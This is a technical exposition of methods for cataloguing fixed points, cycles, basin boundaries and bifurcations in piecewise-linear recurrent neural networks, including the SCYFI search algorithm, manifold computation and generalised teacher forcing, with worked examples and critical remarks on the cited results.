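A network of M units has 2^M fixed-point equations, but a k-cycle needs an on/off pattern for each of its k states, which gives about 2^(Mk) combinations. Some of these are redundant. If all k patterns are the same, the formula normally returns the candidate fixed point of that region, and shifting the patterns by one place describes the same cycle from a different starting state. For one unit and k = 2, only one of the four combinations remains. In larger networks, removing redundant combinations helps little. Ten units have 2^50 combinations for 5-cycles, or about 10^15, and dividing by five still leaves too many to check.

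Exhaustive search is therefore realistic for finding the fixed points of small networks, but for cycles it is realistic only when the cycles are short and the network is very small. A network of twenty units has about a million fixed-point equations, which an ordinary computer can solve in minutes, but finding its 2-cycles requires solving about a trillion.

### The dendritic and shallow variants

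Two later variants make the PLRNN more flexible while keeping it piecewise-linear. The dendritic PLRNN, which *Tractable Dendritic RNNs for Reconstructing Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* introduced in 2022, replaces each unit's ReLU with a weighted sum of B ReLUs that switch on at different thresholds. The name refers to dendrites, the branches on which a nerve cell receives its inputs. Each unit's response is then a line with up to B bends, so the state space has up to (B + 1)^M regions. The paper proves that an ordinary PLRNN with M × B units can reproduce this model exactly, and it derives the fixed points and cycles as above.

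It also describes a clipped version, which subtracts a ReLU without a threshold from each ReLU with a threshold θ. The difference, max(0, z − θ) − max(0, z), stays bounded no matter how large z becomes. If A also shrinks every vector, all trajectories stay bounded, so an auditor can rule out unlimited growth without running a search.

The extra thresholds were meant to allow a smaller state space. On the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of atmospheric convection, a dendritic network with 22 units did at least as well as an ordinary PLRNN with 30 units and about as many parameters. But the ordinary network has 2^30 regions, or about a billion, while the dendritic one, with 20 thresholds per unit, has up to 21^22, or about 10^29. The smaller state space is easier to plot, but complete enumeration is much harder.

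The same paper compared calculated fixed points with known ones. It used the Wilson–Cowan equations, which describe how a pool of excitatory nerve cells and a pool of inhibitory ones influence each other. The researchers set the equations up to have two stable states, simulated trajectories from 400 evenly spaced starting points, and trained a dendritic network with 5 units and 20 thresholds on the results. The fixed points calculated from the trained weights matched those of the equations in position and stability. This tests the training more than the algebra. An unstable fixed point lies between the two stable states, and because almost no trajectory in the data would come to rest there, the network had to learn its position from the movement around it. The network has 21^5 regions, or about 4 million, which is few enough for a computer to check every one.

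The shallow PLRNN (2023) adds a layer of H hidden units:

z(t) = A z(t−1) + W₁ ReLU(W₂ z(t−1) + h₂) + h₁.

Only the M numbers in z carry over to the next step. Each hidden unit switches on or off at a flat boundary in the state space. H hidden units have 2^H on/off patterns, but not all of them need to occur. With three hidden units and M = 2, for example, the boundaries are three lines in a plane. They divide it into at most seven parts, so at least one of the eight patterns is impossible. In their paper on basin boundaries, Eisenmann and colleagues give the general limit on the number of patterns that can occur as the sum of the binomial coefficients "H choose j" for j from 0 to M.

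The difference can be large. In their 2023 paper, Eisenmann and colleagues trained a shallow PLRNN with 6 states and 20 hidden units on the voltage of a rodent nerve cell, and described it as having 2^20 regions. The limit for a network of this size is

1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 + 15,504 + 38,760 = 60,460,

which is less than 6 per cent of the 1,048,576 patterns. For fixed points this hardly matters, since a computer can solve all 2^20 equations anyway. For cycles, the factor of 17 applies at every step.

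### SCYFI, a search that learns from virtual solutions

For larger networks and longer cycles, Eisenmann and colleagues developed SCYFI, short for "Searcher for Cycles and Fixed points". They wanted to follow how a network's fixed points and cycles change during training, which requires repeating the search many times. The algorithm runs for k = 1, then k = 2, and so on up to a chosen maximum. For each k, it works as follows:

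1. Start with a list of all the shorter cycles found so far and an empty list for order k.
2. Choose k on/off patterns at random, one for each state of the cycle. The same pattern may occur more than once.
3. Insert these patterns into the cycle formula and solve for the k candidate states.
4. Check which units are on in each candidate state.
5. If the patterns match those used in step 3, and the candidate does not contain a cycle that is already on a list, add it to the list for order k and reset the counters.
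6. Otherwise, replace the old patterns with those of the candidate and go back to step 3.
7. After a set number of rounds, go back to step 2 and choose new random patterns. Stop when a set number of random starts in a row have produced nothing new.

Step 6 makes the search fast because SCYFI continues in the region where the virtual solution lies, whereas an exhaustive search would discard that solution and try the next pattern.

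In the one-unit network, the search for fixed points takes at most two rounds. If it starts with the unit off, the candidate is 2, where the unit is on. The next candidate is therefore 0.4, which is real. For 2-cycles, there are four possible starts:

| Patterns for z₁ and z₂ | Candidate states | Patterns of the candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | 2, 2 | on, on | continue with on, on |
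| on, on | 0.4, 0.4 | on, on | fixed point already listed |
| on, off | 6/7, −2/7 | on, off | 2-cycle |
| off, on | −2/7, 6/7 | off, on | the same 2-cycle |

Two of the four starts end at the known fixed point and stay there until the rounds run out. So each random start has an even chance of finding the 2-cycle, and the probability that ten starts all miss it is about 0.1 per cent.

### A known method for a hard problem

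For fixed points, this step is the same as a method that researchers in optimisation already used. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, the fixed-point equation can take the form

(I − A − ½W) z − ½W|z| = h,

where |z| contains the absolute value of each activity. Mathematicians call this a generalised absolute value equation. Solving such equations is NP-hard in general, as *A generalization of the Gauss-Seidel iteration method for generalized absolute value equations* (2025) points out, and if one has a solution, it is NP-complete to decide whether there is another. The second result is especially relevant to an audit, because it means that finding one fixed point does not make it easy to tell whether the network has more. If W can be any matrix, almost any equation in which |z| appears with a coefficient of 1 is also the fixed-point equation of some ReLU network. A method that is fast for every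 network is therefore impossible unless P = NP. But this concerns the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier.

A common way to solve these equations is the generalised Newton method, which solves the linear equation for one pattern of signs, takes the signs of the solution as the new pattern, and repeats. According to *On finite termination of the generalized Newton method* (2022), it often reaches the exact solution in a few rounds. Guo (2024), in *Comments on finite termination of the generalized Newton method*, explains that if the method converges, it takes finitely many rounds. There are only finitely many patterns, and once the pattern stops changing, the linear equation gives the exact answer. Guo also proves that the method always converges for a certain class of equations. The one-unit network is outside this class, but the method works there too.

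The search does not always converge. Take two units that each respond only to the other:

z₁(t) = −2 max(0, z₂(t−1)) − 1

z₂(t) = −2 max(0, z₁(t−1)) − 1.

From any start, both activities are at most −1 after one step and exactly −1 from the second step on, so the network's only fixed point is (−1, −1). If SCYFI starts with unit 1 on and unit 2 off, its first candidate is (−1, 1), where unit 1 is off and unit 2 is on. The next candidate is (1, −1), which has the original pattern, so the search alternates between the two for ever. The same happens if it starts with only unit 2 on. The other two starting patterns lead to the fixed point.

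In a network of many such pairs, with no connections between them, a random start succeeds only if no pair begins in the loop. For 20 pairs, the probability of success is 2^−20, or about one in a million, even though the network itself still settles within two steps. Eisenmann and colleagues acknowledge that the search can get stuck among virtual solutions, and they use random restarts to get out. The number of restarts needed depends on the network.

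### Measured speed

To check SCYFI's results, Eisenmann and colleagues calculated by hand which weights give certain two-unit networks stable 2-cycles and 3-cycles. The algorithm precisely reproduced the boundaries of these weight regions, and for one set of weights it found additional structure that the hand calculation had not covered. For some weights, a network has both a stable 2-cycle and a stable 3-cycle, and its starting state determines which one it settles into.

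They then measured its speed in two experiments. In one, they kept the number of units at two and looked for longer and longer cycles, counting how many combinations of regions SCYFI tried before it found at least one cycle of the required length k. The median count grew linearly with k. An exhaustive search would cover 4^k combinations, which is more than a million for k = 10.

In the other experiment, they increased the number of units and counted how many regions SCYFI visited before it found a particular fixed point. The growth depended on the size of the weights. With small weights and a stable fixed point, it was extremely slow and fitted the logarithm of the logarithm of M. With weights of a typical size, it was roughly quadratic. They also tested unusually large weights, which they regard as an upper bound on how badly the search scales. To decide what was typical, they looked at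 361 trained PLRNNs and found that over 95 per cent had matrix norms between 1 and 3. (The norm used here is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector.)

Quadratic growth is far slower than 2^M, but later papers sometimes overstate the result. In their paper on basin boundaries, Eisenmann and colleagues state that the computation SCYFI needs grows polynomially, and often linearly, with the number of units. The linear growth, however, was measured against cycle length in networks of two units. Brändle and colleagues more carefully describe SCYFI as a heuristic that takes linear time under some conditions.

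Both experiments also measured the time to find one object rather than all of them. For small weights, Eisenmann and colleagues set the search budget so that at least 50 of 75 runs found the fixed point, meaning up to a third could miss it. They could not test whether the lists were complete for large networks, because nobody knows the complete lists.

They attribute the speed to searches from very different starting regions quickly converging on the same few regions. In ten networks with 10 units each, the number of different regions the searches visited fell exponentially from one round to the next. This helps if the fixed points are in those few regions. But it also means that a thousand random starts are not independent tests, and the searches could easily miss a fixed point that few starting patterns lead to.

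In the network trained on the nerve cell, SCYFI found a stable 39-cycle that corresponds to the network's spikes. Even with only 60,460 regions, there would be more than 10^186 combinations for a cycle of that length. Finding this cycle is not strong evidence for SCYFI on its own, since running the network for long enough would also reveal it. The unstable fixed points and cycles that SCYFI found in the same network are better evidence, because a simulation would not settle on them.

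### What the linear-time theorem covers

Eisenmann and colleagues also prove that SCYFI converges in at most linear time under certain conditions on the weights. Under these conditions, the norms of the two matrices satisfy ‖A‖ + ‖W‖ < 1.

This condition excludes almost everything one would want to search for. The ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so a single step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most ‖A‖ + ‖W‖. If this sum is below 1, all trajectories converge to each other. The network then has exactly one fixed point and no cycles of period two or more, and running it from any initial state leads to the fixed point. If the sum is 0.9, for example, about 130 steps are enough to reduce the distance to the fixed point by a factor of a million. Such a network cannot even store one bit permanently, because that requires two attractors.

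The proof covers only two ways of choosing the weights. In one, all weights and entries of h are positive or zero. Every candidate then lies in the region where all units are on, so SCYFI needs at most two rounds. In the other, the connections are weak and negative, and the candidates can lie in only a limited number of regions. Eisenmann and colleagues leave other cases open and say that more theory is needed to explain why the algorithm works so well.

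Most trained networks do not meet the condition, since a norm of 1 or more violates it. Norms in the typical range do not guarantee a fast search either. In the network of 20 pairs, ‖A‖ + ‖W‖ is 2, yet only one random start in a million succeeds. Trained networks are unlikely to resemble this one, but the evidence for that comes from the measurements, not the theorem.

### How exact the results are

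The claim of exactness is justified for each individual fixed point or cycle, because each is the solution of a linear equation and the only error is the computer's rounding error. The numerical method, by contrast, requires a judgement about whether q = 10⁻⁸ is small enough. The exact calculation still needs care if an activity is so close to zero that its sign is uncertain, or if an eigenvalue is very close to 1. With an eigenvalue of 0.999, a small error in h can move the calculated fixed point by a thousand times as much.

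The guarantee is much weaker for the list as a whole. Eisenmann and colleagues argue that, with enough random starts, SCYFI will almost surely start in every region and so find every fixed point and cycle. The probability that r random starts all miss a given region is (1 − 2^−M)^r. For 10 units, about 4,700 starts reduce this to 1 per cent, but that still leaves about ten of the 1,024 regions missed on average. A 99 per cent chance of missing none takes up to about 12,000 starts. Checking the 1,024 regions one by one is faster and certain to cover them all. The guarantee therefore offers no advantage over an exhaustive search, and SCYFI is useful because it usually finds the fixed points and cycles with far fewer starts than the guarantee requires.

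The list also leaves out cycles longer than the chosen maximum. *Tractable Dendritic RNNs for Reconstructing Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* reports that, in a PLRNN trained on the Lorenz system, locating all the fixed points took less than a second and locating cycles of up to 40 steps took 20 seconds. Even a network with two units has 2^80 combinations for a 40-cycle, so a 20-second search cannot have checked them all.

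A counting rule similar to the one that revealed missing fixed points in the flip-flop network applies to clipped dendritic networks that, for the reason given above, cannot diverge. Each fixed point contributes the sign of the determinant of I − G, where G is the matrix of its region. If no determinant is zero and no fixed point lies on a boundary, these signs add up to 1, so any other total means that the list of fixed points is incomplete.

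Even a complete list of fixed points can leave out something important. The update

z(t) = 0.9 z(t−1) + 0.2 max(0, z(t−1)) + 0.01

has no fixed points, since the candidates are 0.1 with the unit off and −0.1 with the unit on, and both are virtual. But near zero the state moves by only about 0.01 per step, and it takes 36 steps to get from −0.5 past 0.5. The numerical method would report this as a slow point. In the exact method, such points appear only as virtual fixed points just outside their own regions, which SCYFI uses to continue its search but does not list. An auditor who wants to know where the network might linger should therefore keep the virtual solutions that lie close to a boundary.

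To be certain of finding every fixed point, one has to check every region, which is possible only if there are few enough regions. Researchers can limit the number of regions when they design the network, either by giving only a few units a ReLU or by restricting the rank of the connection matrix.

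## Basin boundaries, chaos and sudden changes of behaviour

The size of the disturbance needed to move a network from one attractor to another depends on the boundaries between their basins, so a list of attractors is not enough to determine it. These boundaries can run through many linear regions.

### Stable and unstable manifolds

Besides its stable manifold, the set of states that converge to it, a saddle has an unstable manifold. This contains the states from which the network converges to the saddle when one runs it backwards, so it shows where trajectories go after they leave. Take a network with state (x, y) and the update

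x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + max(0, y(t) − 1)

y(t+1) = 0.5 y(t),

where f(x) is 2x for x between −2 and 2, 0.5x + 3 above that range and 0.5x − 3 below it. It has stable fixed points at (6, 0) and (−6, 0), and a saddle at (0, 0) with eigenvalues 2 and 0.5. A start at (0, 1) leads to the saddle. A start at (0.01, 1) leads to (6, 0), and one at (−0.01, 1) leads to (−6, 0). The line x = 0 is the stable manifold here, and it separates the two basins.

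In larger networks too, two trajectories that start just on either side of a saddle's stable manifold stay close together until they get near the saddle, where the unstable direction pushes them apart. If a saddle in a network of M units has one unstable direction, its stable manifold has M − 1 dimensions, which is enough to divide the state space as a line divides a plane. With two unstable directions, the manifold has only M − 2 dimensions, and trajectories can go round it. Even a manifold with M − 1 dimensions is not a basin boundary if both sides lead to the same attractor.

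The boundary in the example bends above y = 1. For y between 1 and 2, the network reaches the line x = 0 in one step if 2x + y − 1 = 0, so the boundary is x = −0.5y + 0.5. For y between 2 and 4, it takes two steps, and the boundary is x = −0.625y + 0.75. The boundary has kinks at y = 1, where the ReLU switches on, and at y = 2 and y = 4, from which y reaches 1 in one step and two steps respectively. *Renormalisation of the two-dimensional border-collision normal form* (2021) describes this pattern for a family of two-variable maps, in which the stable manifold is straight near the saddle and has kinks at the border between regions and at the states that lead to those kinks.

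### Following a boundary from region to region

In their paper on basin boundaries, Eisenmann and colleagues compute these manifolds for ReLU networks. They first use SCYFI to find the saddles. For each saddle, the algorithm then works as follows:

1. Compute the eigenvectors in the saddle's region. Those with eigenvalues of magnitude below 1 span the stable manifold, which is flat there.
2. Choose random points on this flat piece and run the network backwards from them until they enter other regions. (For the unstable manifold, use the other eigenvectors and run the network forwards.)
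3. In each new region, fit a segment through the points that have arrived.
4. Continue from the new segments until no new regions turn up or a set number of rounds is over.

Running the network backwards means solving

z(t−1) = (A + WD)⁻¹ (z(t) − h),

where D depends on which units were on in the earlier state, which is still unknown. The algorithm first assumes that the earlier state was in the same region as z(t), solves the equation, and takes one step forwards to check the result. If that doesn't lead back to z(t), it tries the region in which the solution landed, then regions that worked before, and finally combinations with one, two or more units switched.

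Eisenmann and colleagues fit a segment using principal component analysis, which finds the flat surface along which the points spread. If the region's matrix has complex eigenvalues, they use a variant that can fit curved surfaces.

All this assumes that each state has only one predecessor. The one-unit network from the previous section violates this assumption, since both −2 and 2/3 lead to 0. Its slopes, 0.5 and −1.5, have opposite signs, so its update rises and then falls. In larger networks, the determinant of the Jacobian plays the role of the slope, and the network is invertible if the determinants in neighbouring regions have the same sign. Eisenmann and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training loss:

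λ × the average of max(0, −det(A + WD)) over a sample of regions.

The penalty is zero when all the sampled determinants are positive. In networks of 10 to 50 units, applying it to just 1 per cent of the regions, chosen from those that trajectories visit, made the network almost fully invertible. The penalty sped up training on a damped oscillator but did not significantly change training on the chaotic Lorenz-63 system.

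The argument given for the penalty is that trajectories of ordinary differential equations normally never merge, so a faithful model of such a system should be invertible anyway. The argument doesn't apply to every network trained on a task. The one-bit memory, for example, stores its bit by sending many different states to 1, so a penalty that forbids such merging would interfere with its storage.

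### Four tests

To score a computed manifold, Eisenmann and colleagues start the network from points on it and record how close each trajectory comes to the saddle. They divide the square of that distance by the square of the starting distance, so a perfect point scores 0. They then score random points the same way. The manifold's final score is the share of random points that score worse than the worst manifold point, minus the median score of the manifold points. The best possible final score is 1.

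| System | Network | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator | shallow PLRNN, 2 states, 10 hidden units | 0.97 |
| Two-choice decision | AL-RNN, 15 units, 6 with a ReLU | 0.95 |
| Lorenz-63 | shallow PLRNN, 3 states, 20 hidden units | 0.78 |
| Cortical neuron | AL-RNN, 25 units, 6 with a ReLU | 0.76 |

The Duffing oscillator has two resting states that trajectories approach in spirals. The computed boundary between them matched the motion of the original system. The decision network imitates a simple model of how the brain chooses between two options, and it has one attractor for each option. The attractors were 0.34 and 0.32 from the boundary, so it takes a push of about the same size to switch the network's choice in either direction.

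On Lorenz-63, the manifolds looked similar to those that Eisenmann and colleagues computed from the original equations, even though the training data came only from the chaotic attractor. But the median ratio for points on the computed stable manifold was 0.12. The ratio uses squared distances, so a typical point came no closer to the saddle than about a third of its starting distance. The manifold is therefore much less accurate than it looks in a plot.

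The network trained on voltage recordings from a cortical neuron has a stable resting state and a stable 38-cycle that corresponds to regular spiking. It is a different network from the one with a 39-cycle in the previous section. In the network's state space, the boundary between the two basins is 1.2 from the resting state and 2.3 from the lowest point of the cycle, so starting the spiking can take a smaller push than stopping it at that point. However, an electrode can push the cell only in certain directions, and the boundary may be much further away in those directions.

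Here the median for manifold points was almost zero, but about a quarter of the random points scored at least as well as the worst manifold point. Eisenmann and colleagues attribute this overlap to tiny numerical errors, which grow along the unstable direction during the many steps it takes to approach the saddle when an eigenvalue is close to 1.

### Curves and straight pieces

The stable and unstable manifolds of piecewise-linear maps are themselves piecewise-linear, as Simpson (2023) points out in *How to compute multi-dimensional stable and unstable manifolds of piecewise-linear maps*. A linear update turns a straight line into another straight line, so only a border can introduce a kink. Eisenmann and colleagues write that a manifold can become curved when it enters a region where trajectories spiral, but such a curve must be a chain of straight pieces. If the network takes small steps,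 as it does when it approximates a differential equation, the kinks are slight and close together, and the manifold is close to a smooth curve.

The approximation is worse when the steps are large. In the example with x and y, the algorithm as described would fit the piece between y = 1 and y = 2 and extend it through the whole region. At y = 4 it would place the boundary at x = −1.5 instead of −1.75, so it would assign a start at (−1.6, 4) to the basin of (−6, 0), although the network goes from there to (6, 0). For maps with large jumps, Eisenmann and colleagues provide a slower procedure that clusters the points and can fit several segments per region.

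Simpson's method is exact. It starts with a small polygon on the flat part of the manifold, applies the update to its corners, cuts it wherever it crosses a border, and repeats. He proves the result converges to the whole manifold. However, twelve rounds produced 533 polygons for a map with only three variables, and Eisenmann and colleagues consider such methods practical only up to about five dimensions.

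Their own algorithm handles larger networks but has three other limitations. First, a manifold in a chaotic network can fold into a fractal, which no finite set of segments can represent. Second, the computation required can double with each additional ReLU. It hardly increased in their measurements, but they considered only the regions that contain data, and an auditor would also want to know about boundaries elsewhere. Third, the algorithm cannot trace the manifold of a saddle that SCYFI has missed. Some omissions can be detected, because two basins in the same state space must have a boundary. If SCYFI's list contains two attractors and nothing unstable between them, it is incomplete.

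Basin boundaries can also be found in networks that aren't piecewise linear. Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, train a second neural network to compute a function ψ that grows exponentially along every trajectory. ψ is zero on a basin boundary, where trajectories never reach an attractor. For example, for dx/dt = x − x³, ψ is x/√|1 − x²|, which is zero at the unstable point 0 and infinite at the attractors −1 and 1.

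They applied the method to an ordinary recurrent network of 64 units with a one-bit memory. The predicted boundary agreed well with simulations along random curves between the two attractors. Using it, they also found a shorter push across the boundary than aiming straight at the other attractor. But ψ can satisfy its equation and still be zero throughout a basin, or miss part of the boundary, so they had to add corrections to the training. The method also needs known attractors to start from and is not guaranteed to find every boundary.

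All these methods hold the input constant. If the input alternates between two values, the boundary moves at every step. In an example in *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (2020), the boundary lies between the stable manifolds of two saddles, one for each input value. An auditor could use the two manifolds to bracket it, at least in a case this simple.

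### How crossing manifolds establish chaos

The stable and unstable manifolds of the same saddle can cross. A trajectory through such a crossing, called a homoclinic point, comes from the saddle and returns to it. Every later state on this trajectory also lies on both manifolds, so one crossing implies infinitely many, and they crowd together near the saddle. The unstable manifold has to fold back and forth to pass through all of them, while the network keeps stretching it. The stretching drives neighbouring trajectories apart, and the folding keeps them in a bounded region. By the Smale–Birkhoff theorem, the network then has infinitely many unstable cycles as well as trajectories that never repeat.

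This can establish chaos without a long simulation, but it does not show that the chaos is permanent, because a trajectory may be chaotic for a while and then settle into a stable cycle.

Eisenmann and colleagues tested the idea on a two-variable map whose crossings they could also find by hand. The two results agreed, and simulations showed a chaotic attractor. When they varied one of the map's constants, the Lyapunov exponents stayed the same over the whole chaotic range. Mathematicians call this robust chaos. *Robust chaos in orientation-reversing and non-invertible two-dimensional piecewise-linear maps* (2023) studies it using trapping regions, which trajectories can enter but not leave.

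Their result for a human electrocardiogram is less certain. They trained an AL-RNN with 80 units, 4 of them with a ReLU, and estimated a Lyapunov exponent of 0.0074, which means that small differences take about 135 steps to grow by a factor of 2.7. Because the exponent is so close to zero, they also checked whether manifolds cross, and found that those of two different saddles do. They concluded that the signal is chaotic.

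But a one-way connection between two saddles does not prove chaos. A network of three separate one-bit memories, for example, has saddles at (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and some trajectories lead from the first to the second, but it is not chaotic. A proof would also need a connection from the second saddle back to the first. Without one, the main evidence for chaos in the electrocardiogram network is its small positive exponent.

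### What happens when a weight changes

So far the weights have been fixed. To see what happens when one of them varies, take the one-unit network again, with slope 0.5 left of zero, slope s right of zero and constant 1:

z(t+1) = 0.5 z(t) + 1 if z(t) ≤ 0

z(t+1) = s z(t) + 1 if z(t) > 0.

In the previous section, s was −1.5. The network's long-run behaviour for other values is:

| Slope s | Long-run behaviour |
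|---|---|
| 1 or more | growth without limit |
| between −1 and 1 | stable fixed point at 1/(1 − s) |
| between −2 and −1 | stable 2-cycle |
| between −3 and −2 | chaos |
| between −4 and −3 | stable 3-cycle |

Each change from one row to the next is a bifurcation. Eisenmann and colleagues distinguish several types in their 2023 paper on training. As s rises towards 1, the fixed point moves from 10 at s = 0.9 to 100 at s = 0.99 and then to infinity. This is a degenerate transcritical bifurcation, in which a fixed point or cycle moves to infinity as one of its eigenvalues reaches 1.

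At s = −1, the fixed point is at 0.5 and its eigenvalue is −1. Every other state between 0 and 1 belongs to a 2-cycle, because the update sends z to 1 − z and back. This is a degenerate flip bifurcation. When s is below −1, the fixed point is unstable and only one 2-cycle remains.

In a border-collision bifurcation, a fixed point or a state of a cycle reaches the border between two regions and the behaviour changes. The previous section ended with a network that has no fixed points,

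z(t+1) = 0.9 z(t) + 0.2 max(0, z(t)) + 0.01.

If the constant is −0.01 instead, the network has a stable fixed point at −0.1 and an unstable one at 0.1. As the constant rises, the two points move towards each other, meet at 0 and disappear. The network's state, which used to settle from any starting value below 0.1, then grows without limit from every starting value.

Several attractors can also replace a single one. In one of the two-unit examples in the 2023 paper, a stable 2-cycle and a stable 3-cycle replace a stable fixed point when a constant changes sign. The starting state then determines which cycle the network settles into.

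For s between −3 and −2, one can prove that the one-unit network is chaotic. After a few steps, its state always lies between s + 1 and 1. If the state is left of zero, the next one is at least 0.5(s + 1) + 1, which is positive because s is above −3. Every left visit is therefore followed by a right one, and the network spends at most half of its steps on the left. A step on the left halves the distance between neighbouring trajectories, while one on the right multiplies it by |s|. The Lyapunov exponent is therefore at least

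½ ln 0.5 + ½ ln |s| = ½ ln(0.5|s|),

which is positive when |s| is above 2. For s = −2.5, it is at least 0.11. The same argument shows that all the network's fixed points and cycles are unstable, so a catalogue of stable ones would be empty even though the network never diverges.

### Exploding and vanishing gradients

A network can go through many bifurcations during training, because training changes the weights many times. The training algorithm computes each change from the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. The gradient depends on how far the network's states move when a weight changes. For example, the derivative of the fixed point 1/(1 − s) with respect to s is 1/(1 − s)², which is 100 at s = 0.9 and 10,000 at s = 0.99.

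Eisenmann and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a stable fixed point or cycle of a PLRNN undergoes a degenerate transcritical bifurcation, then for every starting point in its basin, the loss gradient tends to infinity as the sequence gets longer. On a sequence of finite length, the gradient is large but finite. For example, at s = 1, a network that starts at 0 has a derivative of 4,950 after 100 steps.

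Their second theorem states that the gradient vanishes at a border collision, but the proof in the appendix covers only the entries of A and W that multiply the activity of the unit at zero. It leaves out the constants h, which matter in the example with two colliding fixed points. The stable fixed point there is h/(1 − a), with a = 0.9. Its derivative with respect to a is 100h, which goes to zero as h does, but its derivative with respect to h is always 10, so training can still move the fixed point by changing h.

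A corollary extends the claim to degenerate flips, on the grounds that a 2-cycle collides with the border at the same time. In the one-unit network with s = −1, this 2-cycle consists of 1 and 0, so one of its states is at the border. But the stable fixed point is at 0.5, away from the border, and its derivative is 1/(1 − s)² = 1/4, not zero. The derivatives for the 2-cycle are also nonzero. They are 1/3 and 2/3, because the weight also multiplies the state at 1. The result on exploding gradients is therefore better supported than the one on vanishing gradients, which holds for some weights at some border collisions.

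### Loss jumps while training on a nerve cell

To look for bifurcations in real training, Eisenmann and colleagues examined how the 272-parameter network with the 39-cycle had learned to imitate its nerve cell. The loss fell overall but jumped up steeply several times, and they ran SCYFI on the weights around one of these jumps. Just before the jump, the network already produced spikes much like those of the cell. Then a small update to the weights took it through a degenerate transcritical bifurcation, and its state diverged towards minus infinity.

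A bifurcation can also produce the behaviour that training is meant to achieve. In a second experiment, they trained a dendritic PLRNN on a simulated nerve cell that spikes regularly. Near one of the loss jumps, a border collision turned the network's fixed point into a cycle. They add that a border collision does not always cause a loss jump. Whether it does depends on the network's behaviour before and after the collision, and a jump is likely if the fixed point becomes unstable.

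These individual cases were chosen because the loss had jumped, so they do not show how often bifurcations occur without a jump. Eisenmann and colleagues also mention an earlier study that found no link between bifurcations and jumps in performance. Their clearest evidence for a link is a smaller experiment in which they trained only two parameters and could map the whole loss surface. The cliffs in that surface lay along the bifurcation curves that SCYFI had computed.

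### Generalised teacher forcing

Hess, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics*, developed a way to train networks on chaotic data by limiting the gradients, which otherwise explode even without a bifurcation. The gradient contains the product of the Jacobians along a trajectory, and the Lyapunov exponent is the average growth rate of that product. A network that reproduces chaos has a positive exponent, so its gradients must grow exponentially with sequence length.

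At each training step, the method replaces the network's state z with a mixture

(1 − α) z + α z̄,

where z̄ is the state inferred from the data and α lies between 0 and 1. This pulls the network back towards the data and multiplies every Jacobian by 1 − α. If no Jacobian can stretch a vector by more than a factor σ, then α = 1 − 1/σ is enough to keep the product from exploding. In practice, Hess and colleagues found this value too cautious. They start with α = 1 and lower it during training, down to a limit that they estimate from the data. Once training is over, the network runs without forcing.

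A shallow PLRNN trained in this way needed only 16 states to reproduce the long-run behaviour of a recording from 64 electrodes on a person's scalp. With the same network, an earlier method that resets the state to the data only at intervals did much worse at this, but it had less than half the error on predictions 20 steps ahead (0.25 against 0.55). Hess and colleagues did not achieve similar gains with dendritic PLRNNs or with tanh in place of the ReLU.

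Eisenmann and colleagues (2023) prove that generalised teacher forcing rules out degenerate transcritical bifurcations during training if α is large enough. Let r be ‖A‖ + ‖W‖. If r is at most 1, any α between 0 and 1 works. Otherwise α must be above 1 − 1/r (for example, above 0.5 when r = 2). This makes every product of the forced Jacobians shrink, so none can have an eigenvalue of 1. In an example they show, the loss fell smoothly with α = 0.1 but jumped several times without forcing. The theorem would cover the α = 0.1 run only if r stayed below about 1.11.

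The theorem describes the forced network, but users run the network without forcing. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) describes forcing as an intervention that changes the network's dynamics during training. In the one-unit network, forcing turns the slope s into (1 − α)s. With s = 1.05 and α = 0.1, the slope during training is 0.945, so the state stays bounded as long as the data do. After training, the slope is 1.05 again and the state grows without limit. The finished network therefore still needs to be analysed, even if its loss curve was smooth.

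### What small weight changes mean for an audit

The results of an audit hold for one set of weights. Rounding the weights to save memory, or training the network a little further, can remove a behaviour or create a new one. In the one-unit network, s = −1.5 and s = −1.99 both give a stable 2-cycle, but the first is 0.5 away from the nearest bifurcation and the second only 0.01. An auditor should therefore report the distance to the nearest bifurcation as well as what the network does.

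An exact catalogue gives two warning signs of a bifurcation. At s = −1.99, the product of slopes that decides the stability of the 2-cycle is −0.995, so the cycle is almost unstable. At s = −1.01, one state of the cycle is at about −0.007, almost on the border. Mapping all the bifurcations would require repeating the search over a grid of weights, as Eisenmann and colleagues did for two parameters. With 272 parameters, even two values for each would give 2^272 combinations, so an auditor can examine only selected changes around the trained weights.

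New attractors may also be hard to find by testing. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) follows an 81-unit memory network as it learns. In the plotted cross-sections of the network's state space, attractors that appeared later had much smaller basins than earlier ones.

Some sudden changes happen without either warning sign at the fixed points. In one of Simpson's three-variable maps, the stable and unstable manifolds of a saddle almost touch, and the stable manifold appears to form the boundary of a chaotic attractor's basin. When he raised one entry of the matrix from 1.5 to 1.51, part of the unstable manifold diverged to infinity, and his simulations suggest that the attractor is destroyed once the manifolds meet. Yet the map's two fixed points are far from the border, and none of their eigenvalues has a magnitude between 0.6 and 1.2. To predict this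 change, an auditor would have to trace the manifolds themselves, which is practical only if the network has few enough regions.

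## Reducing the number of nonlinear units

A piecewise-linear network can be hard to understand even when a computer can check every region for fixed points. With ten ReLUs, the exact description consists of up to 1,024 matrices, and a list of matrices doesn't show why a network oscillates or how it gets from one attractor to another. The division into regions can also be arbitrary. When Brenner and colleagues repeatedly trained ordinary PLRNNs on the same data, the boundaries between regions fell in different places each time.

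Their almost-linear RNN (AL-RNN) keeps the form of the PLRNN but has far fewer nonlinear units:

z(t) = A z(t−1) + W Φ(z(t−1)) + h.

Here Φ applies the ReLU only to the last P of the M activities and leaves the others unchanged. A linear unit never switches on or off, so it adds no boundary, and the network has at most 2^P regions. With 100 units and two ReLUs, there are four regions instead of 2^100, or about 10^30. Exhaustive search for cycles also becomes realistic, because there are only 4^5 = 1,024 combinations of regions to check for 5-cycles and about a million for 10-cycles.

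An AL-RNN includes linear units because measurements rarely cover every variable of a system. The model needs extra dimensions to represent the missing variables and to separate trajectories that look alike in the data. Each extra dimension doubles the number of regions in an ordinary PLRNN, but an extra linear unit in an AL-RNN adds none. Linear units cannot replace ReLUs, however. On the Lorenz-63 system, adding linear units improved the reconstruction when the network had two ReLUs but not when it had one.

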